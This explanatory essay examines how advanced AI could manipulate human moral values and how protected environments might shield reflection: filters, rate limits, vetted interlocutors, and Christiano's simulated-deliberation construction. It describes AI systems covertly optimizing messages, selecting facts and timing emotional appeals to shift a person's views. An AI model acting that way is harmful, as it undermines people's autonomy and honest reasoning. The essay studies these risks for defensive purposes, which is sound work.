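# Designing protected environments for human moral reflection under advanced AI

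## What a protected environment is and what it protects against

A protected environment is a setting for moral reflection in which someone deliberately limits what reaches the participants from outside, who sends it, or how fast it arrives. Moral reflection means thinking and talking about what one values or ought to value, while being ready to change one's mind. Several writers on AI safety have proposed such settings because they expect advanced AI to become very good at changing what people value, whether or not it gives them good reasons.

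Suppose a schoolteacher has inherited some money and wants to work out how much the suffering of farm animals should matter to her. The answer will affect what she eats, how she votes and where the money goes. She reads a daily news summary, follows a discussion group and puts questions to an AI assistant. Most of what she sees on the subject is written by AI systems working for a meat producers' association, an animal charity and a political party. Nobody lies to her, but each system drafts many versions of a message, tracks which ones shift her view, and sends more of that kind. Two months later she holds a firm view and can give reasons for it, but she cannot tell whether she would hold the opposite view if the charity had had the association's budget.

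The three systems use adversarial optimization, which means they search possible messages for those that best move a person toward a chosen view, whether or not the view is well supported. The search can turn up a sound argument if that is what moves her, but it doesn't favour sound arguments. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI change beliefs, ties manipulation to covert optimization for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Adversarial optimization can also be done openly. A charity that stated its aim on every message would not fit the study's description, but it could still test ten thousand wordings on her.

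### Manipulation, and two hard cases

Manipulation here means influence that works in a way the person would reject if they understood it. Philosophers disagree on the definition, and competing definitions classify cases differently. One common definition, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That report contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason.

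Definitions of manipulation based on concealment have trouble with some familiar tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* counts it as manipulation when a friend nags continually or makes it clear that he will sulk if he does not get his way, though neither tactic is hidden. Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that counterexamples have severely undermined the accounts based on hidden influence, subverted autonomy and bypassed rationality. Klenk also rejects the most influential alternative, which treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The working definition above at least covers nagging, because the schoolteacher would not accept "he wore me down" as a way of reaching a moral view, even though she sees exactly what the nagging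 friend is doing.

A true but selectively chosen fact is a harder case. The association's system correctly tells her that inspectors found no breaches at the dairy nearest her town. The system picked that report out of forty, most of which did find breaches, because it was the most likely to reassure her. She draws a fair conclusion from what she has. But she would object if she saw the other thirty-nine reports and the rule the system used to choose among them, so the message counts as manipulation.

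But everyone chooses which facts to mention. A friend who tells you the one fact she thinks most relevant leaves out the rest, and a lawyer in court has a duty to leave some things out. The schoolteacher would accept the friend's rule for choosing, and she would accept the lawyer's because she knows about it and expects to hear the other side. So the same fact can be manipulation from one sender and ordinary conversation from another.

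Manipulative and legitimate influence are also hard to separate in experiments. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants and found that a Google model could shift beliefs and behaviour. Every group received one-sided information, including the control group, which only read cards. In one condition, the model was given a covert goal but told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of belief may come from manipulative cues, legitimate ones or both.

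A moving story raises a different problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes in a review of research on manipulation that emotional framing can sway judgment through cues unrelated to an argument's merits. But people also learn from emotion. Suppose the charity sends the schoolteacher an account of one sow's life in a crate, and it upsets her. If the account is accurate and typical, she has learned something about confinement that she would not have learned from a table of floor areas, and on reflection she would be glad to have read it. Now suppose the charity's system held the story back until the week her dog died, because it had learned that grieving people are easier to persuade. She would reject that way of influencing her, even though the text is the same.

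A guard in a protected environment who reads only the message therefore cannot tell the two deliveries of the sow's story apart. The guard must either know why the sender chose this message for this person at this time, or set limits that don't require knowing this, such as a limit on how many messages come through.

The definition has a weakness that rewording cannot fix. It depends on what the person would reject, and a patient manipulator could start by changing that. For example, someone who has slowly come to think that strong conviction is itself good evidence will look back on the process and approve of it. For this reason, many writers judge actual thinking against idealized deliberation, the thinking a person or group would do with ample time, information and safety. A related term, value drift, means a change in a person's values that the person would not endorse after careful thought.

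### Corruption by accident and on purpose

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but the working definition does not require intent, because some of the harm at issue can occur without ill will. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, made this point in 2018 when he described two problems he thought the field was neglecting.

One danger is that well-meaning AI may corrupt human values by accident. Machine-learning systems are known to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool them, and under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those they learned in. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be sturdier. AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development could not keep up and their values would give more or less random answers. It could offer options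 that some parts of human motivation find irresistible, as games and social media already do. An AI sincerely trying to find out what people most like would in effect be searching for adversarial examples against them. A person who asked for help with a moral question might get an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but expected AI to make them much worse by speeding up technology faster than people learn to handle it.

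The other problem is that rival AI systems may corrupt people's values on purpose. When many AI systems serve different owners, each owner gains by shifting other people's values in a direction that suits the owner, even where those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai argued that attackers have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the view or has begun to act in the attacker's interest. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify a test for this. The inspection report and the sow's story suggest why. Dai added that people with complicated values and moral uncertainty start at a disadvantage against AI systems with simple goals.

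One researcher who replied to Dai thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looks. People have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuition, and they should be able to use it to notice when something is wrong, since reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai answered that the two can err in the same direction, as they do whenever people reason toward what they already want. Checking one against the other may work most of the time against human persuaders, with cults among the exceptions, and still fail against a much stronger search for persuasive arguments. I think Dai has the stronger argument, because most of reasoning's successes come from subjects such as engineering, where a mistake can be discovered when a bridge collapses, and a mistaken theory of what matters can last indefinitely without that kind of correction.

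The surest defence would be to cut off all outside contact, including contact with other people, since any of them might be passing on words an AI composed. Dai raised this option and noted that it would protect a person from manipulation but badly harm their moral development. The schoolteacher alone in a cabin is safe from the meat producers' association, but she never hears the objection that would have improved her view. Workable proposals therefore use partial insulation, which blocks, shortens or delays some outside messages to participants.

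### Time to think, and shelter from competition

Two larger ideas lie behind these proposals. The older is the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what is worth aiming at before it does anything irreversible. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early statements. In one interview, he imagined extinction risk reduced to basically zero and perhaps ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, a short time for a civilization that might last billions of years. Ord guesses that the period would last centuries or more, while ordinary life and most kinds of progress continue. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* includes other estimates of up to a million years.

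A long reflection gives people time and physical safety, but it is not yet a protected environment because it doesn't specify which arguments and experiences reach them. MacAskill preferred an arrangement in which AI systems did moral philosophy, offered arguments and perhaps created new moral experiences, while humans kept the final judgment. Dai worries about AI influencing people through such arguments and experiences, and ten thousand years of exposure could make the problem worse. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a state of society on track for a near-best future. The essay's provisional list of conditions includes structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, but it doesn't yet explain how to do this.

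The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes deliberation, in which people learn, talk and work out what they want, from competition, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Competition pushes people toward whatever beliefs help them win. Christiano proposes separating the two rather than pausing competition until everyone has finished thinking, because a pause would mean halting even economic development that could give somebody an edge later. For example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each leave the competing to AI systems that gather and defend resources and keep Alice and Bob safe. Alice and Bob would meanwhile think at their own pace, and later direct the resources their systems had gathered. If the systems are competent and loyal, what Alice and Bob conclude need not depend on the competition around them.

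Christiano admits that persuasion does not fit this division because it belongs to both sides. Alice needs to hear about Bob's experience and his best arguments, but every conversation also gives Bob a chance to filter what she hears, mislead her and play on her fears. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but either might turn hostile in the meantime, which would make meeting again dangerous. They could also agree early not to manipulate each other. Christiano expects the result to be messy and doubts that a clean answer exists.

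Christiano also concedes that competition now weeds out some bad thinking. A community with terrible habits of reasoning ordinarily loses ground to communities with better ones, but under full separation it would keep its share of the world's resources however deluded it became. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, the pseudonymous writer Larks raises the same worry about the long reflection. Larks argues that if war, growth and expansion were all restrained, ideas would spread more because they were fun to believe or useful for shaming opponents, and less because they helped anyone deal with reality. The evidence for this is thin, and rests largely on a contrast between universities and private firms and on Japan's centuries of seclusion. The argument also works better for facts than for values, since winning a war is poor evidence of being right about justice. Larks replies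 that practical work trains habits of careful thought that moral philosophy can borrow. Christiano proposes keeping some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

Since separation leaves the problem of persuasion open, designers have to decide what passes between the people thinking and everyone else. They have five main instruments:

- A low-bandwidth channel carries only a few bits or a short, simple message at a time, which leaves an attacker less room to search for effective wording.
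- Screening has people or AI systems examine a message before a participant sees it, in order to block it or attach a warning.
- A vetted interlocutor is a person or AI system that someone has checked and approved before it may talk with participants.
- A rate limit caps how many messages, or how much change in circumstances, a participant meets in a given time.
- Delayed exposure holds a message back for a set time, or makes the participant wait between hearing it and acting on it.

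All five need an administrator to decide what enters, who takes part and when each one ends. In the schoolteacher's case, the administrator would hold much of the power that the three AI systems held before.

### How large the danger is

How much effort this deserves depends partly on how the threat compares with failures of intent alignment, in which AI does not try to do what its users want. Estimates of the gap differ widely. In the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes judged the threat from persuasion to be maybe a tenth as large as the threat from standard alignment failures. Barnes added that the two overlap, and that one might equally say a quarter of alignment-type catastrophes would involve society-wide persuasion.

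Barnes gives two reasons for worry. The first is that training data is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations in which paid listeners report their opinions afterward. The second is that an AI companion or assistant does not run short of hours to spend with each person, as human persuaders do. In one of Barnes's scenarios, which closely resembles the schoolteacher's situation, an assistant proves reliable on everything its user can check, so she comes to trust it on questions she cannot check and lets it summarize her news.

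On the other side, Barnes noted that evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to manipulate people, that the CIA's MKUltra programme achieved little, and that only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called the number very made-up. Fluent assistants have since arrived, and the party-switching figures are weak evidence of their effects because they predate them.

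In a written exchange with Dai, an alignment researcher gave a much lower estimate, putting the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 from persuasion and roughly 1 in 10 from failures of intent alignment. Dai put the ratio of the two risks between one and five. The researcher counted only catastrophes that solving persuasion alone would have prevented, and argued that for one to happen, people would have to choose to use AI this way, attack would have to beat defence, and the damage would have to be permanent. The researcher also thought that dozens of other speculative risks were about as plausible, and that a society ruined by persuasion would probably have been so bad at coordinating that something else would have ruined it anyway. The researcher said beforehand that a calculation favouring persuasion would only have made them doubt the calculation, so the hundredfold gap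 is better read as their prior judgment than as a result of the calculation.

Christiano disagrees with Dai more mildly. He accepts that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values, and differs mainly on which problem is most worth working on now. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November 2025, still lists intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI among the problems that need more attention.

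These ratios matter for deciding where to spend effort now, but much less for deciding whether a protected environment would be worth having later. If intent alignment fails, the AI systems guarding the environment are themselves a threat, and its rules will not protect anyone. If intent alignment succeeds, the schoolteacher still has her problem, because all three systems writing to her were doing exactly what their owners wanted. Barnes similarly suspected that persuasion poses bigger risks in a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense but still lacks the philosophical competence to keep persuasion from spoiling its reflection.

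## When refusing to hear an argument is reasonable

If the people in a protected environment reason well, keeping arguments from them seems to do only harm. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 supports this view. It shows that free evidence cannot lower an ideal reasoner's expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the reasoner thinks each one is. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one that correctly reflects only a little (Torsell, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, 2024).

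Suppose the schoolteacher can bet $1 at even odds on a horse that she thinks is as likely to win as to lose. On average, betting gains her nothing. A tipster offers her a free forecast. She expects a favourable tip half the time, and thinks the horse has a 70% chance of winning after a favourable tip and a 30% chance after an unfavourable one. If she listens, she will bet only after a favourable tip, when the bet is worth 40 cents on average, so listening is worth 20 cents. Even if the tipster were useless, she would lose nothing by listening, because she could bet as before.

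The general proof has the same shape. A reasoner must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world s, and can first make an observation with possible results e. If U(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s, her two policies have these expected utilities:

- Choose now: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)
- Look, then choose: Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)

Someone who chooses before looking must pick one action to cover every possible result. Looking first lets her pick the best action for each result, and she can still pick the same one every time, so she does at least as well.

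The assumptions are stricter than they seem. "Free" means that looking at the evidence takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. Ahmed and Salow list the other assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must not affect the events that the action's success depends on. The reasoner must update by conditionalization, which means replacing P(s) with P(s | e) when she learns e. She must then choose the action with the highest expected utility, and she must know in advance that she will update and choose this way.

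Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds that learning must not change what the actions are worth. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may be better off not learning who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Schwarz's version of the proof also assumes that the reasoner's basic desires stay the same, which moral reflection puts in doubt. The theorem can still apply to the schoolteacher if she has a settled wish to do what is right and is unsure only about what that is. But if a message makes her care about different things, the theorem gives her no assurance, because she will no longer be acting on the desires she had when she agreed to listen.

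Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which a reasoner who meets Good's standards of rationality should still refuse to look. The hand of an unmarked clock can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance reveals its position only to within one step. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so her evidence favours even although the true number is odd. The reverse happens whenever the true number is even. She can buy a bet on odd or a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Before looking, she would decline both. After looking, she would always buy the losing one, and she can foresee this. She could work out the exact position if she knew exactly what her evidence was, but Ahmed and Salow reply that people cannot always tell this, though they grant that the point is open to dispute.

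The clock case is artificial, but the reason for refusing applies more generally. She can predict that the evidence will mislead her and that she will not be able to correct for it. Persuasion can also meet both conditions.

### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

The theorem still holds when a source is biased, provided the listener knows how the source chose its evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as probable as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He must honestly report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert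 witness.

Out of 100 defendants, his best design gives an incriminating result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees such a result, she works out that the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough for her to convict.

| Out of 100 defendants | No evidence | Prosecutor's design | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 0 | 30 | 30 |
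| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows exactly what the prosecutor was trying to do. She is right 70% of the time with or without his evidence, so listening has not made her less accurate and Good's theorem holds. But in every 100 cases, the prosecutor has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, and only he has benefited from the investigation.

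This limits how reassuring the theorem is. Many readers who reason perfectly from true statements can still reach the conclusion a sender wanted. They can protect themselves, while still listening, by requiring more certainty before they act. If the judge insisted on 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get only about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about three of them wrongful.

Adding an opposing source is another natural remedy, but it can backfire. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied senders who must give up some payoff to disclose verifiable information. In that setting, each sender may reveal less when others reveal more, and under some conditions an extra sender leaves the listener worse off. Good's proof doesn't cover this case, because the new source changes what the old ones choose to say.

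### An argument found by searching

Unlike the judge, who knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, the schoolteacher usually doesn't know how a message reached her. When she doesn't, the theorem fails in a much more ordinary way.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that any particular line of argument for it will be convincing with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A friend thinks of one line of argument, tries it and finds it convincing. The probability the listener gives the claim should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

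Now suppose that a persuader tried 20 independent lines of argument and showed her one that worked. If the claim is true, he was almost certain to find one. If it is false, all 20 would fail with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, so he still had a 98.8% chance of finding one. Her belief should move only to 1 / (1 + 0.988), or about 0.503. The argument is now almost no evidence for the claim, even though it is word for word the one her friend might have offered. Even a short search weakens the evidence considerably. Her belief should be 0.73 if he tried two arguments, 0.60 if he tried five and 0.53 if he tried ten.

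The persuader's full record, however, would be excellent evidence. About 16 of the 20 lines should work if the claim is true and about 4 if it is false, so knowing how many worked would nearly settle whether it is true. But he withholds that count, much as the meat producers' system withheld the other 39 inspection reports.

If she doesn't know about the search, she will believe the claim at 0.8 when she should believe it at 0.503. Suppose she is considering giving away her inheritance, and the gift would do one unit of good if the claim is true and two units of harm if it is false. She should give only if she is at least two-thirds sure. She would have kept the money and done no harm if she had heard nothing, but the argument persuades her to give, which on average does about half a unit of harm. Refusing to listen would therefore have been the better policy. Ahmed and Salow credit an earlier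 paper by the economist John Geanakoplos with showing that Good's theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things or think wishfully.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the same problem with a salesman who wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things, such as that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. With enough signs to choose from, he could lead a trusting buyer to believe anything. To avoid being misled, the buyer has to update on the fact that the salesman *chose to mention* the stamp. dkl9's *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023) replies that such a case is still some evidence, because an arguer with ordinary resources often cannot make a convincing case for a false claim. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since 0.503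 is still more than 0.5. But the reply assumes ordinary resources, and a system that can draft ten thousand versions of an argument overnight has far more.

General suspicion helps only partly, and it leads listeners to give honest arguments too little weight. If the schoolteacher thinks there is an even chance that any given argument came from a 20-way search, her credence should move to about 0.60 whoever is speaking. That includes her friend, whose honest argument deserved 0.8.

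### Refusing because one already knows

These grounds for refusal concern how the message reached the listener. People more often refuse because they are sure the conclusion is wrong, and a well-known paradox makes this seem more reasonable than it is. Saul Kripke presented the paradox in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published it in 1973. The argument is that if I know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I may disregard all future evidence against it.

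The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates the problem with a parked car. I know that my car is in the parking lot. A reliable colleague, Doug, then reports seeing one just like it towed away. By the reasoning above, I may dismiss Doug's report, then the towing company's phone call, and then the empty space where I left the car. Harman's answer was that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* gives a numerical example. If knowing something requires a confidence of at least 0.95 and I start at 0.96, Doug's report can easily lower my confidence below 0.95. I then no longer know where my car is or that Doug's report is misleading.

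Kripke thought this missed part of the problem. A dogmatist could act before any evidence arrived, either by resolving to ignore it or by arranging never to encounter it. Beddor imagines hiring an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep unwelcome evidence away. A protected environment does the same thing, so the replies to Kripke are relevant to it.

Beddor replies that it is irrational to intend to do something one knows will be irrational when the time comes. He takes this from a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the following afternoon. By the afternoon the money will either be in the bank or not, so there will be no reason to drink, and anyone who foresees this cannot rationally form the intention. Similarly, I cannot rationally plan to ignore Doug if I know that ignoring him will be irrational once he has spoken.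 The encyclopedia's account uses Good's theorem to extend this argument to avoiding evidence altogether. By that theorem, turning down free evidence is irrational, so planning to turn it down is irrational too.

That extension depends on the theorem's assumptions. It is an objection to a bodyguard for someone who would have handled the evidence well, but not for someone who has good reason to expect that she will take searched-for arguments at face value, as the schoolteacher does when she reads her daily summary. Kripke himself later added that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one."

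*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) goes further and defends dogmatism about anything a person knows. It compares such a person to an airport guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous and so can wave him through without a scan. But a guard who only thinks he knows this can't tell the difference. The paper acknowledges this risk and sets it aside by stipulating that the person does know. Designers of a protected environment can't make that stipulation, especially about moral questions.

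The encyclopedia's example of an auditor is a better model. The auditor learns beforehand that someone will hand him a biased list of facts, and he ignores the list when it arrives. He does so because of evidence about the list and its compiler, so he doesn't need to be sure that the accounts are in order. He would drop his objection if he learned that the list was complete. The schoolteacher can reasonably refuse a message on the same basis if she has evidence that someone selected it and she cannot correct for the selection. Being sure whether animals matter would not be a good enough reason.

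### Arguments above one's skill level

It is hard to know how a message was selected, so many people use a cruder rule. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world when young and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when he read other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors and ignore the arguments. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true. In the 20-argument example, the evidence likewise shrinks toward zero as the search gets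 longer.

Alexander thinks that politicians, salesmen and smooth-talking partners could argue most people into anything on most subjects, so people are sensible to refuse any belief that sounds "weird". One of his readers, a law student, gave a moral example. Nearly everyone who helped bring compulsory sterilization to the United States had what seemed very good legal and scientific arguments. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, who gave no reasons.

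Butler's vote shows that a person can be right to resist an argument without being able to answer it. It is weaker support for a rule against weird beliefs, because sterilization didn't sound weird to educated Americans in the 1920s. Alexander notes that what sounds weird depends on one's upbringing, and that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. The rule therefore favours whatever the people around someone already believe. Alexander partly accepts this drawback. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. He applies the rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning.

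### What a filter throws away

An administrator who blocks messages on participants' behalf can cause the same kind of loss on a larger scale. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are manipulative. A filter blocks 90% of the manipulative messages (90) but also 20% of the 900 legitimate ones (180). Two-thirds of the 270 blocked messages are therefore legitimate, even though the filter classifies most messages of both kinds correctly. But it also reduces the manipulative share of what participants read from 10% to 1.4%.

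The filter blocks two legitimate messages for each manipulative one, so it is worth using only if the average manipulative message does more than twice as much harm as the average legitimate one does good. The ratio depends on how common manipulation is. If 500 of the 1,000 messages were manipulative, the same filter would block 450 of those and only 100 legitimate ones, so fewer than a fifth of the blocked messages would be legitimate. Strict filtering therefore makes more sense during an election campaign flooded with AI messages than in a quiet year.

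These calculations treat each message as separate, but people tend to repeat arguments. If the filter's mistakes are random, a sound argument that five people send independently will almost certainly get through at least once. But a persuader who sends 20 versions of a manipulative message, each with a 10% chance of getting past the filter, will get at least one through about 88% of the time, so the filter gives weak protection against a persistent sender. A filter that keeps making the same mistake is much worse for sound arguments, because resending them doesn't help.

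A filter is most likely to make that kind of repeated mistake with unfamiliar moral arguments. This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Later results seldom reveal moral mistakes, so whoever builds the filter has to rely on signs of manipulation. Plausible signs include an unknown sender, a conclusion that almost everyone rejects, a strong appeal to feeling and a demand for a large change in how people live. An argument against slavery, sent to the citizens of a slaveholding society, would have had all of these. Familiar arguments are at less risk because people have already worked out the objections to them and a screener can recognize the sound versions.

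A filter's overall error rate can hide how often it blocks unfamiliar moral arguments. Suppose that 50 of the 900 legitimate messages contain such arguments. A filter that blocks 40 of those 50, and 140 of the remaining 850, wrongly blocks 20% of legitimate messages overall but 80% of those with unfamiliar arguments. Mill objected that a silenced opinion may be true. His objection has particular force for the 40 blocked arguments, because participants are the least likely to think of them on their own.

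The filter can also make the participants overconfident. The encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher Rachel Fraser on Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron with tiny droplets and discounted those whose readings fell far from the plausible range. This made his result look more precise, but Fraser finds it viciously circular. The entry defends Millikan by comparing his data to a jigsaw, where a good fit among most of the pieces can show that the leftovers come from another puzzle. Other physicists could also check his result by measuring the charge again, whereas a group has no such check if it screens out moral arguments because they don't fit and then takes its growing agreement as a sign that it was right.

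### Missing voices and discredited voices

Blocking messages can also change what participants think of the people who sent them. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two structures that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident, whereas in an echo chamber, insiders have actively excluded outside voices and discredited them. Someone in an echo chamber may still hear the other side often, but as Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* explains, insiders have prepared her to disregard it.

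Nguyen argues that mere exposure to evidence can break a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. If the schoolteacher's environment only delays the charity's messages for a month, she is in a bubble, and can leave it by reading what she missed. If the administrator has taught her that the charity's people are manipulators, their messages will confirm what she was told. Both a moving story and a calm reply to her doubts will look like tricks. Nguyen thinks that a person may have to radically rebuild their beliefs to escape an echo chamber, and that people inside one can reason conscientiously and still go wrong.

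The usual case for insulation pushes toward an echo chamber. Participants will want to know why messages are not reaching them, and the answer is that outsiders may be using AI to search for whatever words will persuade them. Participants who apply that answer to every outsider will assume that outsiders would be just as likely to make an argument if its conclusion were false. Alexander takes this view of arguments about ancient history, and these participants would extend it to all arguments from outside. Outsiders could then never correct a mistake made inside, including a mistake about whether outsiders deserve trust.

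Giving no reasons would avoid this, but participants could not then judge the administrator. The administrator would do better to give reasons as specific as the auditor's. If the administrator tells the schoolteacher that the association's system picked one inspection report out of forty, she can ask for the other thirty-nine. She learns to distrust that one selection but can still trust the inspectors, the charity, and even the association's next message if it includes all the reports. If the administrator says only that outsiders are trying to manipulate her, she has nothing to check and may still believe it long after she leaves.

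## Defining people's values by a simulated long deliberation

Every real protected environment needs an administrator whom its participants have to trust. One family of proposals tries to avoid this by having an AI work out what people would conclude if they thought for a very long time in complete safety, and then act on that conclusion. Nobody ever physically does the thinking, so there is no actual conversation into which an outsider could insert a manipulative message.

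The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing them down. Idealized deliberation then serves as the AI's goal as well as a standard for judging how people actually think. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what was, to his knowledge, the first precise version that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

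### Christiano's 2012 construction

Suppose the AI is meant to serve the schoolteacher. Researchers first put her in a closed room and record everything that reaches her and everything she does in response. They could also scan her brain.

They then define a model of her, called H, as the simplest program that would have given the recorded responses to the recorded inputs. The definition specifies this program without anyone having to find it, just as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi" specifies a digit that nobody has calculated.

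The model's setting, called T, is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that announced the construction, Christiano wrote that T could be defined as a textbook Turing machine or as a version of the programming language Python with no memory limit. The simulated schoolteacher sits at this computer and can run any program she likes. Christiano expected her to start by making herself a very pleasant place to work and finding colleagues, who might be copies of herself, models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

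When she and her colleagues have finished thinking, however long that takes, they return one number between 0 and 1. In symbols:

- H = the shortest program p for which p(recorded inputs) = recorded outputs
- U = the number that H returns after working with T
- The AI chooses the action a with the highest E[U | a], the value of U it expects given that action

A single number may be enough to guide an AI, because the people inside the simulation can use their computer to work out what the AI outside is doing and return a high number if they approve. One reader compared this to a trade in which the simulated people give the AI a high number, its only goal, in return for the changes they want in our world.

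The AI could never run this calculation, and Christiano did not intend it to. It would estimate the result, much as the schoolteacher's friends know without ten thousand years of simulation that she would give a low score to an AI that tortured people. Another reader doubted that the AI could do the same. Suppose the researchers replaced the record with a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can reverse in practice, and defined H as the model that an unlimited computer would find after reversing it. The definition would still pick out the schoolteacher, and her friends would still know what she thought of torture, but the AI could not learn it from the definition. The original record might be nearly as hard for it to read. Christiano answered that the AI could use the models people have of each other, or ask people directly. Language models trained on human writing can now predict that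 people would condemn torture, so the objection is much weaker in easy cases. It still applies to questions like how much weight the schoolteacher would give to animals after a thousand years of thought.

The definition of H has its own problem. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, pointed out that if the universe follows simple deterministic laws, the shortest description of someone's behaviour may essentially describe the whole universe. Such a program would match the record perfectly, but it would not represent the schoolteacher separately, so no one could use it to simulate the schoolteacher at a new computer.

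An exact copy of her brain is probably out of reach too, but the construction may not need one. In a comment on Arbital's *Faithful simulation*, Christiano suggested calling a model adequate if an equally capable judge would struggle to distinguish it from the real person by behaviour alone. Some critics worried that minds are so fragile that a slightly wrong model would behave nothing like her. Christiano replied in *What is paul-boxing?* that fragility helps, because a model that goes badly wrong after a small error soon contradicts the record and is ruled out.

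### Extrapolating wishes or outsourcing the work

Yudkowsky's older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would also have an AI act on what people would want under better conditions. He defines it as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we hope to be. It covers all of humanity and gives weight to wishes that people's improved selves would share. Yudkowsky describes how people should be better but, unlike Christiano, gives no program for computing what they would want. Christiano says almost nothing about how the simulated people should improve themselves. He calls his method "explicit" extrapolation because it is based on what a person would actually do in a favourable environment.

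*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply from 2012, objects that this approach leaves the whole problem to imaginary people. It argues that to build an AI friendly to the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers would work out how the worm makes decisions, choose how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI, rather than ask a simulated worm to do it. Humans are much harder, but the same steps apply: researchers would explain how people decide, improve that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to the AI. The reply also says that anyone able to simulate a human brain would probably already have non-human AI.

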